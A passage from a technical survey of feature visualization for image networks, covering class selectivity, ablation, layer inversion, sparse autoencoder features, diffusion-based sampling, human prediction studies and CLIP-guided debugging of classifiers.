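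They also plotted the penultimate activations for five breeds of dog in two dimensions. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The images from Fourier-based methods collapsed to a single point away from all the photographs, while DeepInversion's images fell in the right clusters and VITAL's fell near their centres. Methods that match hidden-layer statistics did better on both measurements, which is unsurprising because they optimize for that match.

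Neither result provides much information about the layers where Geirhos and colleagues' class images did worst. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 was enough to produce high-quality images, although their standard settings match five parts of the network. An image can therefore look good without any direct constraint on the middle layers.

Matching activation statistics also does not necessarily raise a correlation that compares activations position by position. If a channel's activations at four positions are (6, 1, 0, 0) in a synthetic image and (0, 0, 1, 6) in a photograph, the sorted values match perfectly and VITAL's loss is zero, but the rank correlation is about −0.89. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, so synthetic images might still compare well on average, but this would have to be measured. There appears to be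 no published repeat of the experiment from 2025 or 2026 that uses DeepInversion, VITAL or a newer diffusion-based method.

### Units that never fire

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for silent units, whose activation is zero for every image in the training set. These made up between 2.28% and 4.36% of all units in three ResNets. Visualizations of silent units look ordinary. The paper shows ten visualizations, five of them from silent units, and identifies those five in a footnote because readers cannot be expected to tell them from the others.

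For example, suppose one unit computes ReLU$(x_1 + x_2)$ and another computes ReLU$(x_1 + x_2 - 10)$, and the two pixels never add up to more than 8 in any photograph. The first unit is active for many photographs and the second for none. If the ascent maximizes the value before the ReLU, as it did in Erhan and colleagues' work, both units have the same gradient and the same visualization, an image with two bright pixels. At $(6, 6)$ the second unit has an activation of 2, but no photograph has those pixel values.

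A silent unit outputs zero for every training photograph, so it does not affect how the network classifies them. Its visualization correctly shows a pattern that would activate the unit, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses that pattern as a feature.

The same mistake is possible with active units. A visualization shows what drives a unit but not where the unit's output goes. If someone reversed the sign of every connection leaving a wheel detector, its visualization would still show wheels, but wheels would count against "bicycle" and in favour of "zebra". Neuroscientists distinguish a cell's receptive field, the inputs it responds to, from its projective field, the cells it influences. In a 1988 paper that Geirhos and colleagues cite, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski argued that a neuron's function depends on both.

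Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading but its outputs for photographs stay almost the same.

### Measuring how class-like a hidden unit is

Class images would be a better guide to hidden layers if most hidden channels served one class each. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience to quantify this. For each channel, they average the activation over all positions and over all test images of a class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean of the others, the class selectivity index is

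$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} .$$

The index runs from 0, when a channel has the same average for every class, to 1, when it is active for only one. For a network with 1,000 classes, some imaginary channels would have these values:

| Average activation of the channel | Class selectivity index |
|---|---|
| 2 for zebras, 0 for everything else | 1 |
| 2 for each of 100 vehicle classes, 0 for everything else | 0.82 |
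| Rises evenly from 1 to 2 across the classes | 0.14 |
| 0 for zebras, 1 for everything else | 0.0005 |
| 1 for every class | 0 |

A channel can have a high index without being specific to one class, as the vehicle detector shows, and a channel with a low index can still carry information about classes. The channel that is silent only for zebras has an index of almost 0, yet its silence distinguishes zebras perfectly from the other classes. Morcos and colleagues note this second limitation and repeated their experiments with mutual information, a measure that also counts information about several classes. The results were similar.

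*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the same name for a different measure, which depends on the labels of the images that activate a neuron most. It is 0 if those images all have different labels. The vehicle detector would probably score low on this index because its top images could come from many vehicle classes. Values from the two measures are therefore not comparable.

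### Class information grows with depth

Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity increased with depth in both an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. This agrees with a 2016 experiment in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear classifiers to predict the class from all of a layer's activations, and predicted it more accurately from deeper layers. In the measurements of neural collapse described earlier, class averages also moved apart towards the output.

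Early layers contain some coarse class information. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found that the early layers of convolutional networks could separate broad groups of classes quite well, even after a few passes through the training data. The later layers took much longer to develop detectors that separate individual classes. The networks' mistakes followed the same hierarchy. When the researchers sorted the ImageNet classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors were confusions between classes in the same large group, either natural things such as plants and animals or artefacts such as vehicles and devices.

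This partly explains why the class images of Geirhos and colleagues resembled their class only in late layers. Early layers respond to few features that are specific to "goldfish", so a goldfish class image can have little in common with goldfish photographs there. But in those layers, photographs of the same class were more similar to each other than photographs of different classes, probably in part because early layers separate broad groups such as animals and vehicles. The class images did not show even that similarity.

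### Removing selective channels

Morcos and colleagues then tested whether class-selective channels matter more to the network than other channels do. In three networks, they ablated the channels one at a time, setting each channel's activation to zero for every input, and measured how much the loss on test images increased.

In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removal (rank correlation 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (correlation −0.428). This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

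They warn that studying highly selective units, or using activation maximization to find the best inputs for single units, may therefore be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes, and leave open whether the result extends to features such as edges or fur. A 2018 study by Hiroshi Ukita suggests it may not. Ukita found that removing channels that were highly selective for edges at one angle harmed classification more than removing channels that were not.

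Ablation can also underestimate a channel's importance. Suppose two channels each add 5 to the zebra score, and "zebra" leads its nearest rival by 8. Removing either channel leaves a lead of 3 and causes no error, but removing both puts "zebra" behind by 2. Testing one channel at a time would therefore make both seem unimportant. When Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues removed many units together in 2018, their results suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all.

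Removing units can also hurt some classes without much change in overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Zhou and colleagues removed class-selective units and found that accuracy fell for particular classes, while gains for other classes often compensated. The classes that got worse were not always the ones the units were selective for, which is another reason not to infer a channel's role from the class that activates it most.

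### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a channel from a finished network shows what happens when the other channels can't adjust to its absence. It does not show whether the network needed to learn selective channels in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to

$$\text{loss} = -\log P_c(x) - \alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $c$ is the correct class and $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity index over the hidden convolutional layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalizes it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

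A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% after ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When training penalized selectivity with $\alpha = -1$, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity was about a third of its original level and accuracy was indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. Only penalties stronger than this lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every setting tested, down to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

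On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. A ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG-16 lost about 1% when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

One objection is that selectivity might have shifted to combinations of channels, where the penalty could not reduce it. Suppose two channels have average activations of $(2, 1)$ for zebras and $(1, 2)$ for bicycles. Each channel has an index of only 1/3, but the direction $2h_1 - h_2$ gives 3 for zebras and 0 for bicycles, so its index is 1. Class images visualize a direction in the penultimate layer, so they could remain highly class-specific even if no single channel were.

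Leavitt and Morcos checked for this first by comparing the layers of different networks with a measure that is unaffected by rotating or otherwise linearly remixing the channels. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than remix the same activations. Second, they searched each layer for the combination of channels with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. They suggest that these layers may be protected from the penalty by being close to the output, where the network needs directions that separate the classes.

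These experiments make it hard to argue that hidden channels mostly detect individual classes, or that they should. The experiments covered only convolutional image classifiers, and none of the training experiments used full-size ImageNet.

### Later findings on selectivity

Selectivity may have benefits that accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't measure. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, while reducing it made them more resistant to naturally occurring changes in the image.

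*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. Some of the selective channels in a finished network might therefore be left over from a stage when they were more useful. The paper's finding is in some tension with the earlier experiments, in which most networks trained under the penalty from the start and many still did well. Those experiments did not vary when the penalty applied, apart from one set of controls that phased it in over the first five passes, so they can't show whether selectivity matters more at one stage of training than at another.

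## Visualizing hidden layers without a class target

If most hidden channels do not detect individual classes, the obvious way to study one is to maximize its own activation instead of a class score. Back-propagation then starts at that channel's layer, so later layers cannot affect the image. Deleting the class weights, or replacing them with weights for different classes, would not change the image.

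### From one unit to a whole layer

Let $a_{k,p}(x)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ in the chosen layer, which has $P$ positions. The common objectives differ in how much of the layer they include:

| Target | Quantity to maximize | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | $a_{k,p}(x)$ | What does this filter respond to at this one position? |
| Channel average | $\frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_{k,p}(x)$ | What does this filter respond to anywhere in the image? |
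| Direction $v$ | $\dfrac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert a(x)\rVert}$ | What kind of image produces this mixture of activations? |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{k,p} a_{k,p}(x)^2$ | What does the layer already detect in this image? |

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximize a channel. The pattern repeats across the picture, which makes it easy to see but can hide how a single unit behaves. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) explains this with two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell fires for stripes at one angle and exact position, while a complex cell fires for stripes at that angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. Maximizing the activity of either cell usually gives a single striped patch, so the pictures look the same. Maximizing a channel's average doesn't distinguish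 the two kinds of unit either, because the pattern raises the average at every position, whether or not each unit tolerates a shift.

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimize a whole batch of images for one unit and maximize

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha\sum_i \log p(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i\neq j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation, $p$ is a model of how plausible an image is, and $d$ is the distance between two images, measured in the activations of the preceding layer. The formula uses the smallest distance because rewarding the average could split the images into two halves at opposite extremes, with identical images within each half. The team chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

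In one early layer of VGG-19, this at least doubled the smallest distance between images compared with random starts, and increased it 100-fold for some units. Units in a network with random weights allowed much less variety, so VGG-19 must have learned this tolerance. One unit responded to a dark grid regardless of the position or orientation of its lines. Another required a round shape in the lower half of its field, but the shape could be many sizes and colours. ResNet-50, trained on the same classes, had far fewer units that responded to a pattern regardless of its exact position.

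A direction combines many channels. The formula for visualizing one divides the dot product by the length of the activations, because the dot product alone can be large just because the activations are strong. For a direction that weights two channels equally, activations of $(10, 0)$ have a larger dot product than $(3, 3)$, but only $(3, 3)$ matches the direction's equal weighting. In *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seemed to have a clear meaning, though less often than single channels did.

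*Probing the Probes* uses the direction formula on ResNet-50 to check directions fitted to labelled concepts. The picture for "car" contained roads and plants. The paper then fitted a second direction for each concept, using only the original direction's false positives as positive examples, so none of the positive examples for "car" contained a car. Across 148 concepts, the second directions averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing. A direction can therefore score well on accuracy while responding largely to a concept's usual surroundings, and a picture of the direction can reveal this.

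The DeepDream objective has no single feature as its target. Its gradient is $2\sum a_{k,p}\,\partial a_{k,p}/\partial x$, so each activation's influence is proportional to its current size. If a fur channel has an activation of 3 and a wheel channel 1, the fur channel counts three times as much in the next step. Starting from a photograph, the ascent exaggerates whatever the layer already detects there. A silent channel has no influence at all, and it stays silent unless a change made for other channels happens to activate it. A DeepDream image is therefore a poor inventory of a layer's features. (Yin and colleagues use the name "DeepDream" differently, for a class image with simple penalties.)

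Mahendran and Vedaldi use a related method called caricaturization, which maximizes $\sum_{k,p} a_{k,p}(x)\,a_{k,p}(x_0)$. The activations of the original photograph $x_0$ are fixed weights, so a channel that becomes active during optimization gains no influence.

### One procedure for convolutional networks and transformers

Zhu and Cangelosi apply the channel objective to both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. A transformer has no channels in the usual sense, but it keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each image patch. Zhu and Cangelosi treat each entry in the list as a channel and combine its values over all the tokens. If they are averaged, the objective for entry $k$ is

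$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,k}(x),$$

which is the channel average with $T$ tokens in place of $P$ positions. The rest of the procedure is the same for every network.

The early layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, gave edges and fine textures. Its middle layers gave honeycombs, checkerboards and spirals, and its later layers gave fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. In the transformer, the first two layers gave dots and stripes, but by the fifth layer the patterns were complex and extended across the image. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that transformers form global features earlier than convolutional networks do. They also report that larger models tend to have more abstract features, which people find harder to interpret.

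The progression in MobileNet fits what Zeiler and Fergus saw in 2014. The claim about size has weaker support, because the study covers only four networks, the largest is also the only transformer, and the comparison is by eye. Zhu and Cangelosi acknowledge that the ascent is harder in large transformers. A confusing picture may therefore result from a poor search or from an abstract feature, and it is hard to tell which.

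### What a layer retains

Inversion asks how much of a photograph one could recover from a layer's activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi record the activations $a(x_0)$ of a photograph, start again from noise and search for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_0)\rVert^2}{\lVert a(x_0)\rVert^2} + R(x),$$

where $R$ stands for the penalties on intensity and total variation. If the layer has discarded some detail, different random starts can fill it in differently, and the differences between the results show what is missing.

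Inversion can show a difference between the two small networks that their identical class images cannot. Network A has separate hidden units for each pixel, while network B's hidden units respond only to $3x_1-4x_2$ and its negative. Suppose the photograph is $(0,-6.25)$, which scores 25 in both networks. Inverting network A's hidden layer recovers $(0,-6.25)$, apart from the slight effect of any penalty. In network B, every image with a score of 25 fits equally well, and a weak squared-norm penalty selects one close to $(3,-4)$. Inversion therefore shows that network B's hidden layer has lost the separate pixel values.

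Reconstructions from AlexNet's first few layers were almost perfect. All the convolutional layers kept details of the particular photograph, but these became blurrier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers showed rearranged parts of the object. Even the 1,000 class scores retained something specific about a photograph of a red fox. For most layers, with suitable settings, the network gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same label as the original, so the errors were usually too small to change the label.

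When an image was reconstructed several times from the same layer of VGG's 16-layer network, the results varied more in deeper layers. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in the position of the legs. Those from a fully connected layer showed several birds or parts of birds at different sizes. This suggests that some of the repeated objects in class images appear because the late layers really are insensitive to number and position.

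Inversion can also use only some of a layer's channels. CaffeNet's early layers process their channels in two separate groups. Reconstructions from one group preserved mainly colour, and those from the other preserved edges and brightness.

However, a layer can retain information that no later layer uses, such as the exact green of a lawn. Inversion also describes the layer's activations as a whole, so it does not show which channel responds to the lawn.

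### Stergiou's method: targets from real photographs

Stergiou combines activation maximization with a target taken from photographs. The method works as follows:

1. Run a set of photographs through the network and record their activations in the chosen layer.
2. Place the photographs on a flat map by their activations and divide them into clusters, much as in the facet method of Nguyen and colleagues.
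3. In each cluster, take the ten photographs nearest the centre. If photograph $n$ lies at distance $d_n$ from the centre, its weight is $w_n = e^{1/d_n}/\sum_m e^{1/d_m}$.
4. Use these weights to average the photographs, which gives the starting image, and to average their activations, which gives the target $t$.
5. Keep only the $k$ channels that are most active in the target. The published examples use 30, 50 or 100.
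6. Change the image step by step to lower the loss

$$L = D(a,t) - \sum_{j\in \text{top } k} a_j\cdot t_j + \lambda\sum_j \lVert a^{\text{prev}}_j\rVert_1 .$$

The term $D$ grows with the distance between the image's activations and the target in the selected channels. The dot product rewards activity that follows the target's pattern, and the last term discourages unnecessary activity in the previous layer. During the search, the program also blurs and denoises the image and favours changes near the centre. It gradually weakens these constraints.

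The weights strongly favour typical photographs. With only three photographs, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the weights would be about 63%, 23% and 14%.

Both main terms of the loss are necessary. Suppose two selected channels have target activations of $(2,1)$. The dot product is 5 for an image that matches the target, but 20 for an image with activations of $(10,0)$, which lacks the second feature. The distance term penalizes this imbalance. If $D$ were half the squared distance, the best activations would be $(4,2)$, twice the target in the same proportions. The method therefore combines caricaturization with inversion, restricted to a few channels.

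The loss contains no class score, so the class weights do not directly influence the image. The only evidence that the method works is pictures, with no measurements or tests with people. In every published example, the target photographs all came from a single ImageNet class ("banana", "padlock" or "screw").

Class information therefore returns through the choice of photographs. The channels most active on screws are a biased sample of the layer's channels, and probably wouldn't include one that detects fur. In a large residual network, Stergiou's images for later layers showed metallic surfaces and the shapes of screw heads, which were absent from the images for earlier layers. Because every layer was given the same photographs, this comparison does show how the layers differ, but only in how they represent screws. A class-agnostic picture of a layer would need photographs from many classes,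 which the procedure allows.

As with those facets, some of the shape and colour may also come from the averaged starting image. Each picture combines up to 100 channels, so readers cannot tell from it which channel produced which part.

### From polysemantic units to SAE features

Targeting a single channel avoids this mixing only if the channel has one meaning. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A varied set of images can reveal all three, but they still seem unrelated.

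A common explanation, called superposition, is that a layer represents more features than it has channels. Suppose a layer with two channels represents cat faces as $(1,0)$, grass as $(0,1)$ and car bodies as $(0.7,0.7)$. The first channel is active for both cat faces and car bodies, so its visualization may show either or both. Each of the three directions has one meaning, but the network contains no list of them.

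A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It turns a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations:

$$z = E(h), \qquad \hat h = Wz + b .$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while allowing only a few components of $z$ to be active. For example, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) used autoencoders with 7,680 components for most of their networks and allowed 38 to be active for each image patch. Column $k$ of $W$ is the direction of SAE feature $k$, and $z_k$ is the activation to maximize.

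In the two-channel example, the autoencoder can represent $(0.7,0.7)$ with one active component, "car", or with two, "cat" and "grass". Because it favors fewer components, it selects "car", which is wrong if the photograph shows a cat on a lawn. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of channels, so their features can overlap less and such mistakes should be rarer. However, an SAE feature is an estimate made by a second network, and it can also have several meanings.

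SAE features also come without names, so researchers still need to visualize them. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside an image generator. It first strengthens a feature while the generator draws a picture, then runs 100 steps of activation maximization starting from that picture. The paper evaluates its results by eye, on the grounds that there is still no accepted measure of how well people can interpret them.

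### EnergyDPS: sampling images with a strong feature

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the search for a single best image with random sampling. Its method, EnergyDPS, is designed to draw images from the distribution $q(x)\propto p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}$ introduced earlier. A diffusion model supplies $p(x)$, and $s(x)$ is the feature's activation.

For example, suppose 90% of natural images have an activation of 0, 9% have 5 and 1% have 10. If $\beta$ multiplies an image's weight by ten for every 5 points of activation, the three groups have relative weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so they make up 32%, 32% and 36% of the new set. Searching a dataset for activations above 7 would return only the last group, and gradient ascent could produce activations higher than any in the dataset.

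EnergyDPS adds a correction to each step of the diffusion model:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}\, s\big(\hat x_0(x_i)\big).$$

Here $x'_{i-1}$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, $\hat x_0$ is the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture, and $\zeta_i$ sets the step size. The method measures the feature's activation on this estimate because the image is mostly noise in the early steps, and the vision network was trained on clean photographs. The gradient shows how to change the noisy image so that the finished picture activates the feature more. The method needs no prompt, unlike DiffExplainer, and does not push the images towards a chosen label, as a method with a class target would.

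In the rating study of 100 DINOv3 features described earlier, the human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 out of 4, against just under 2 for MACO and DiffExplainer. The two AI raters also preferred it, with scores of 2.90 and 3.09. None of the raters knew which method had made the images. The features came from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, and each method was adjusted to reach roughly the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that activate the feature most. EnergyDPS's average activation, 16.2, was slightly lower than MACO's, so stronger activation does not explain its lead.

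A lead of almost a full point on a four-point scale is large, and the agreement among raters makes it more credible. But the scores measure how clear an idea the images convey, not whether that idea correctly describes the feature. The raters also did not score the real photographs that activate each feature most, which would have been a demanding comparison. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximization.

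### Can people predict hidden activations?

Asking people to predict a channel's activation on new photographs tests their understanding more directly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues did this for hidden channels of Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

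Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images made by the *Feature Visualization* method. With real photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result, and people familiar with neural networks did no better than others.

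Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of test when they replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the channel's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the channel does not respond to. Comparisons between networks are therefore unreliable unless they correct for this. The advantage of real photographs probably still holds, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed people a single strongly activating example and no weak ones. Accuracy was 73% with a real photograph and 65% with a synthetic image.

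A more serious objection is that people can match photographs without knowing which part matters, for example by looking for cows when the channel detects grass. Supporters of synthetic images expect them to show the relevant part more clearly, because optimization should include only what causes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021) tested this with two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other, then asked participants to choose the copy with the higher activation.

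Participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66–67% with real photographs or other kinds of examples, and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have been right 63% of the time. Synthetic images therefore helped slightly, but no more than photographs. The squares were all the same size and could not isolate a small detail, so a finer test might still show an advantage for synthetic images. Fel and colleagues adapted this task for their study of MACO class images, but none of their four conditions used real photographs.

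Single units are no easier to understand in larger and newer networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks. With real photographs as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and no newer network's units were clearly easier to understand than those of Inception V1, the oldest. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all nine networks. Adversarial training made the synthetic images of a ResNet-50 considerably more useful, but still much less useful than photographs.

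The test had used photographs with the most extreme activations. When the team instead chose new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and fell sharply with real examples. An image of what activates a unit most is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to more ordinary photographs. Part of the weakness of synthetic images may be technical, because researchers had developed the method mainly on Inception V1. Zimmermann and colleagues did, however, adjust its main settings for each network.

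These three studies tested individual channels or units, many of which may be polysemantic. Colin and colleagues tested SAE features in the last layer of six vision transformers, with 377 participants and tasks in which they could not guess by elimination. Each participant saw a MACO image, nine real photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median location score was 86 for a transformer trained on class labels. It was about 80 for DINOv3 and CLIP, which were trained without class labels, and 71 for DINOv2.

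People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but located those features least accurately, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only how clear a visualization seems. This study can't separate the effect of the MACO images from that of the photographs, because everyone saw both together. It also covered features chosen for their importance to ImageNet predictions, so it provides little evidence about earlier layers or features that no class uses.

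The most recent alternative changes a feature inside the network and shows the effect as a picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, take a photograph's activations $h$ and move them along an SAE feature's direction:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k .$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 strengthens it. A separate network, trained to reconstruct photographs from such activations, then turns $h'$ back into an image. Comparing the images with the feature weakened and strengthened can distinguish features that are active in the same places, such as the presence of spots on a bird and their density.

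They gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, various kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs would activate it more. For 1,000 DINOv3 features from each dataset, it was correct this often:

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edited reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
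| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edited images helped with birds, where features differ in fine details, but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Adding ordinary photographs with low activations worked better in both cases. The judge was an AI model, so the results might differ for people, and the comparison did not include images made by activation maximization.

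## Linking hidden features to the classes that use them

A picture of what activates a hidden channel does not show which classes the channel counts for or against, and this information is needed to explain or correct a particular mistake. Some researchers combine the hidden feature and the class in one objective to produce a single picture for both. Others first measure which features matter for a class, then visualize those features one at a time.

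### CLIP-Illusion: a unit and a class in one picture

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, combine the two targets in order to debug classifiers. Their procedure starts with photographs that the network has misclassified. For each one, it looks for a small change $\omega$ to the penultimate activations $h$ that would correct the prediction, by minimizing

$$-\log P_y(h+\omega) + 0.1\,\|\omega\|_1 + 0.01\,\|\omega\|_2 ,$$

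where $y$ is the correct class. The first penalty keeps most entries of $\omega$ at or near zero, so only a few units stand out as too active or not active enough. The program keeps the top five for each photograph and counts which units keep recurring.

A person then has to find out what these units detect. Ordinary visualizations often fail here, because, as Nguyen and colleagues had pointed out in 2016, they assume that each neuron detects only one type of feature. Ju and colleagues therefore add a class score. Their method, CLIP-Illusion, maximizes

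$$\big(D_{\text{CLIP}}(x,c) + \epsilon\big)\,\big(a_n(x) + \gamma\, S_c(x)\big).$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of the unit, $S_c$ is the class score, and $D_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's measure of how well the image matches a text description of the class. The constant $\epsilon$ limits the effect of mismatches between CLIP and the classifier. Finally, the program masks the parts of the image where the unit is barely active.

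Ju and colleagues keep $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that the class does not crowd out the unit. The four-feature classifier from earlier shows how this can happen. Its "zebra" score has weights of 2 for stripes, 1 for grass, 0 for curves and −1.5 for wheels. If someone studies the curve detector with "zebra" as the added class, the best activations of total length 1 are:

| $\gamma$ | Stripes | Grass | Curve | Wheel |
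|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |

At $\gamma = 1$, stripes are already twice as active as the feature under study. The stripe detector would reach a much higher activation at the same setting, 0.95, because stripes raise the zebra score anyway. It therefore makes sense to add only classes that give the unit a large weight, as Ju and colleagues do when they look for a unit's different meanings.

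They observed the same trade-off in ResNet-18. With a small $\gamma$, a unit's pictures looked similar whichever class they added. As $\gamma$ rose, the pictures showed more of the added class, and the unit's activation fell somewhat.

A small $\gamma$ doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the CLIP factor also raises the scores of images that match the class. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, an image with a CLIP match of 0.2 and a combined activation and class score of 30 gets $(0.2 + 0.1) \times 30 = 9$. An image with a match of 0.3 and a combined score of only 24 gets $(0.3 + 0.1) \times 24 = 9.6$, so it ranks higher even though it may excite the unit less.

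### Easier to read, and useful for repairs

Ju and colleagues made pictures of one unit in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 for the 25 classes that give it the largest weights. The pictures for "fireboat" and "suspension bridge" showed long diagonal lines, those for "saltshaker" and "thimble" showed groups of round holes, and those for "Maltese dog" and "orangutan" showed animal faces. The published selection includes only pictures that match photographs that strongly activate the unit, so this match is not independent evidence.

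In a user study, 20 people from the general public and eight computer-vision practitioners compared three pictures of the same unit and chose the one they found easiest to understand.

| Method | General public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 17.4% | 3.8% |
| Unit and class score, without CLIP | 39.9% | 16.3% |
| CLIP-Illusion | 42.7% | 80.0% |

For the general public, most of the improvement came from adding the class score, and CLIP added little. But the question named the class, which favors any picture that resembles that class. The study also measured only how easy the pictures were to understand, so a picture could score well and still give a false idea of what the unit detects.

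The debugging experiments tested the units by changing the network. Once someone has identified a harmful unit, the procedure retrains the last layer with an extra penalty. The penalty takes the ratio of the class's probability to what it would be if the unit were silent, and pushes that ratio towards a chosen value. A ratio of 1 means the unit makes no difference to the class's probability.

In five trials, every training photograph of one animal class contained a second object, such as a chair with every dog, and the test photographs did not. The repair raised accuracy in all five, by 2.7 to 23.3 percentage points. Simply shrinking the unit's contribution to the class lowered accuracy in three of the five trials. On a dataset of flowers, accuracy for the worst class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 84.7% to 84.3%. One of the units involved responded to a watermark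 on photographs of sweet peas.

The gain was smaller on a dataset in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 66.0% to 68.4%, or to 72.4% with a different rule for when to stop training. A competing method that uses additional labelled images reached 83.6%.

These repairs are good evidence that the chosen units contributed to the errors. They are weaker evidence that the pictures helped people choose those units, because the search for $\omega$ had narrowed the choice to about 30 units before anyone looked at a picture. Ju and colleagues did not test whether people would have chosen worse from the same 30 with ordinary visualizations.

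CLIP also causes some errors. The text for one ImageNet class is "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", and the picture made for it could include Donald Trump's face beside the instrument. The results were hard to interpret when the classifier was for Lego bricks, which are unlike most of the pictures in CLIP's training data.

### Facets that are not classes

Faceted feature visualization makes several pictures of the same neuron, each steered towards one facet, a broad kind of content such as faces or written text, instead of a class. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP's image network. The method suits CLIP because its neurons often respond to one subject in very different forms. One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and the written word "spider". An ordinary visualization might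 show only one of these or a confusing mixture.

According to Ju and colleagues, the method needs a collection of images to define the facets, while CLIP-Illusion uses the classifier's own labels instead. But facets do not depend on a list of output classes, so they can show text or faces in a network that has no class for them.

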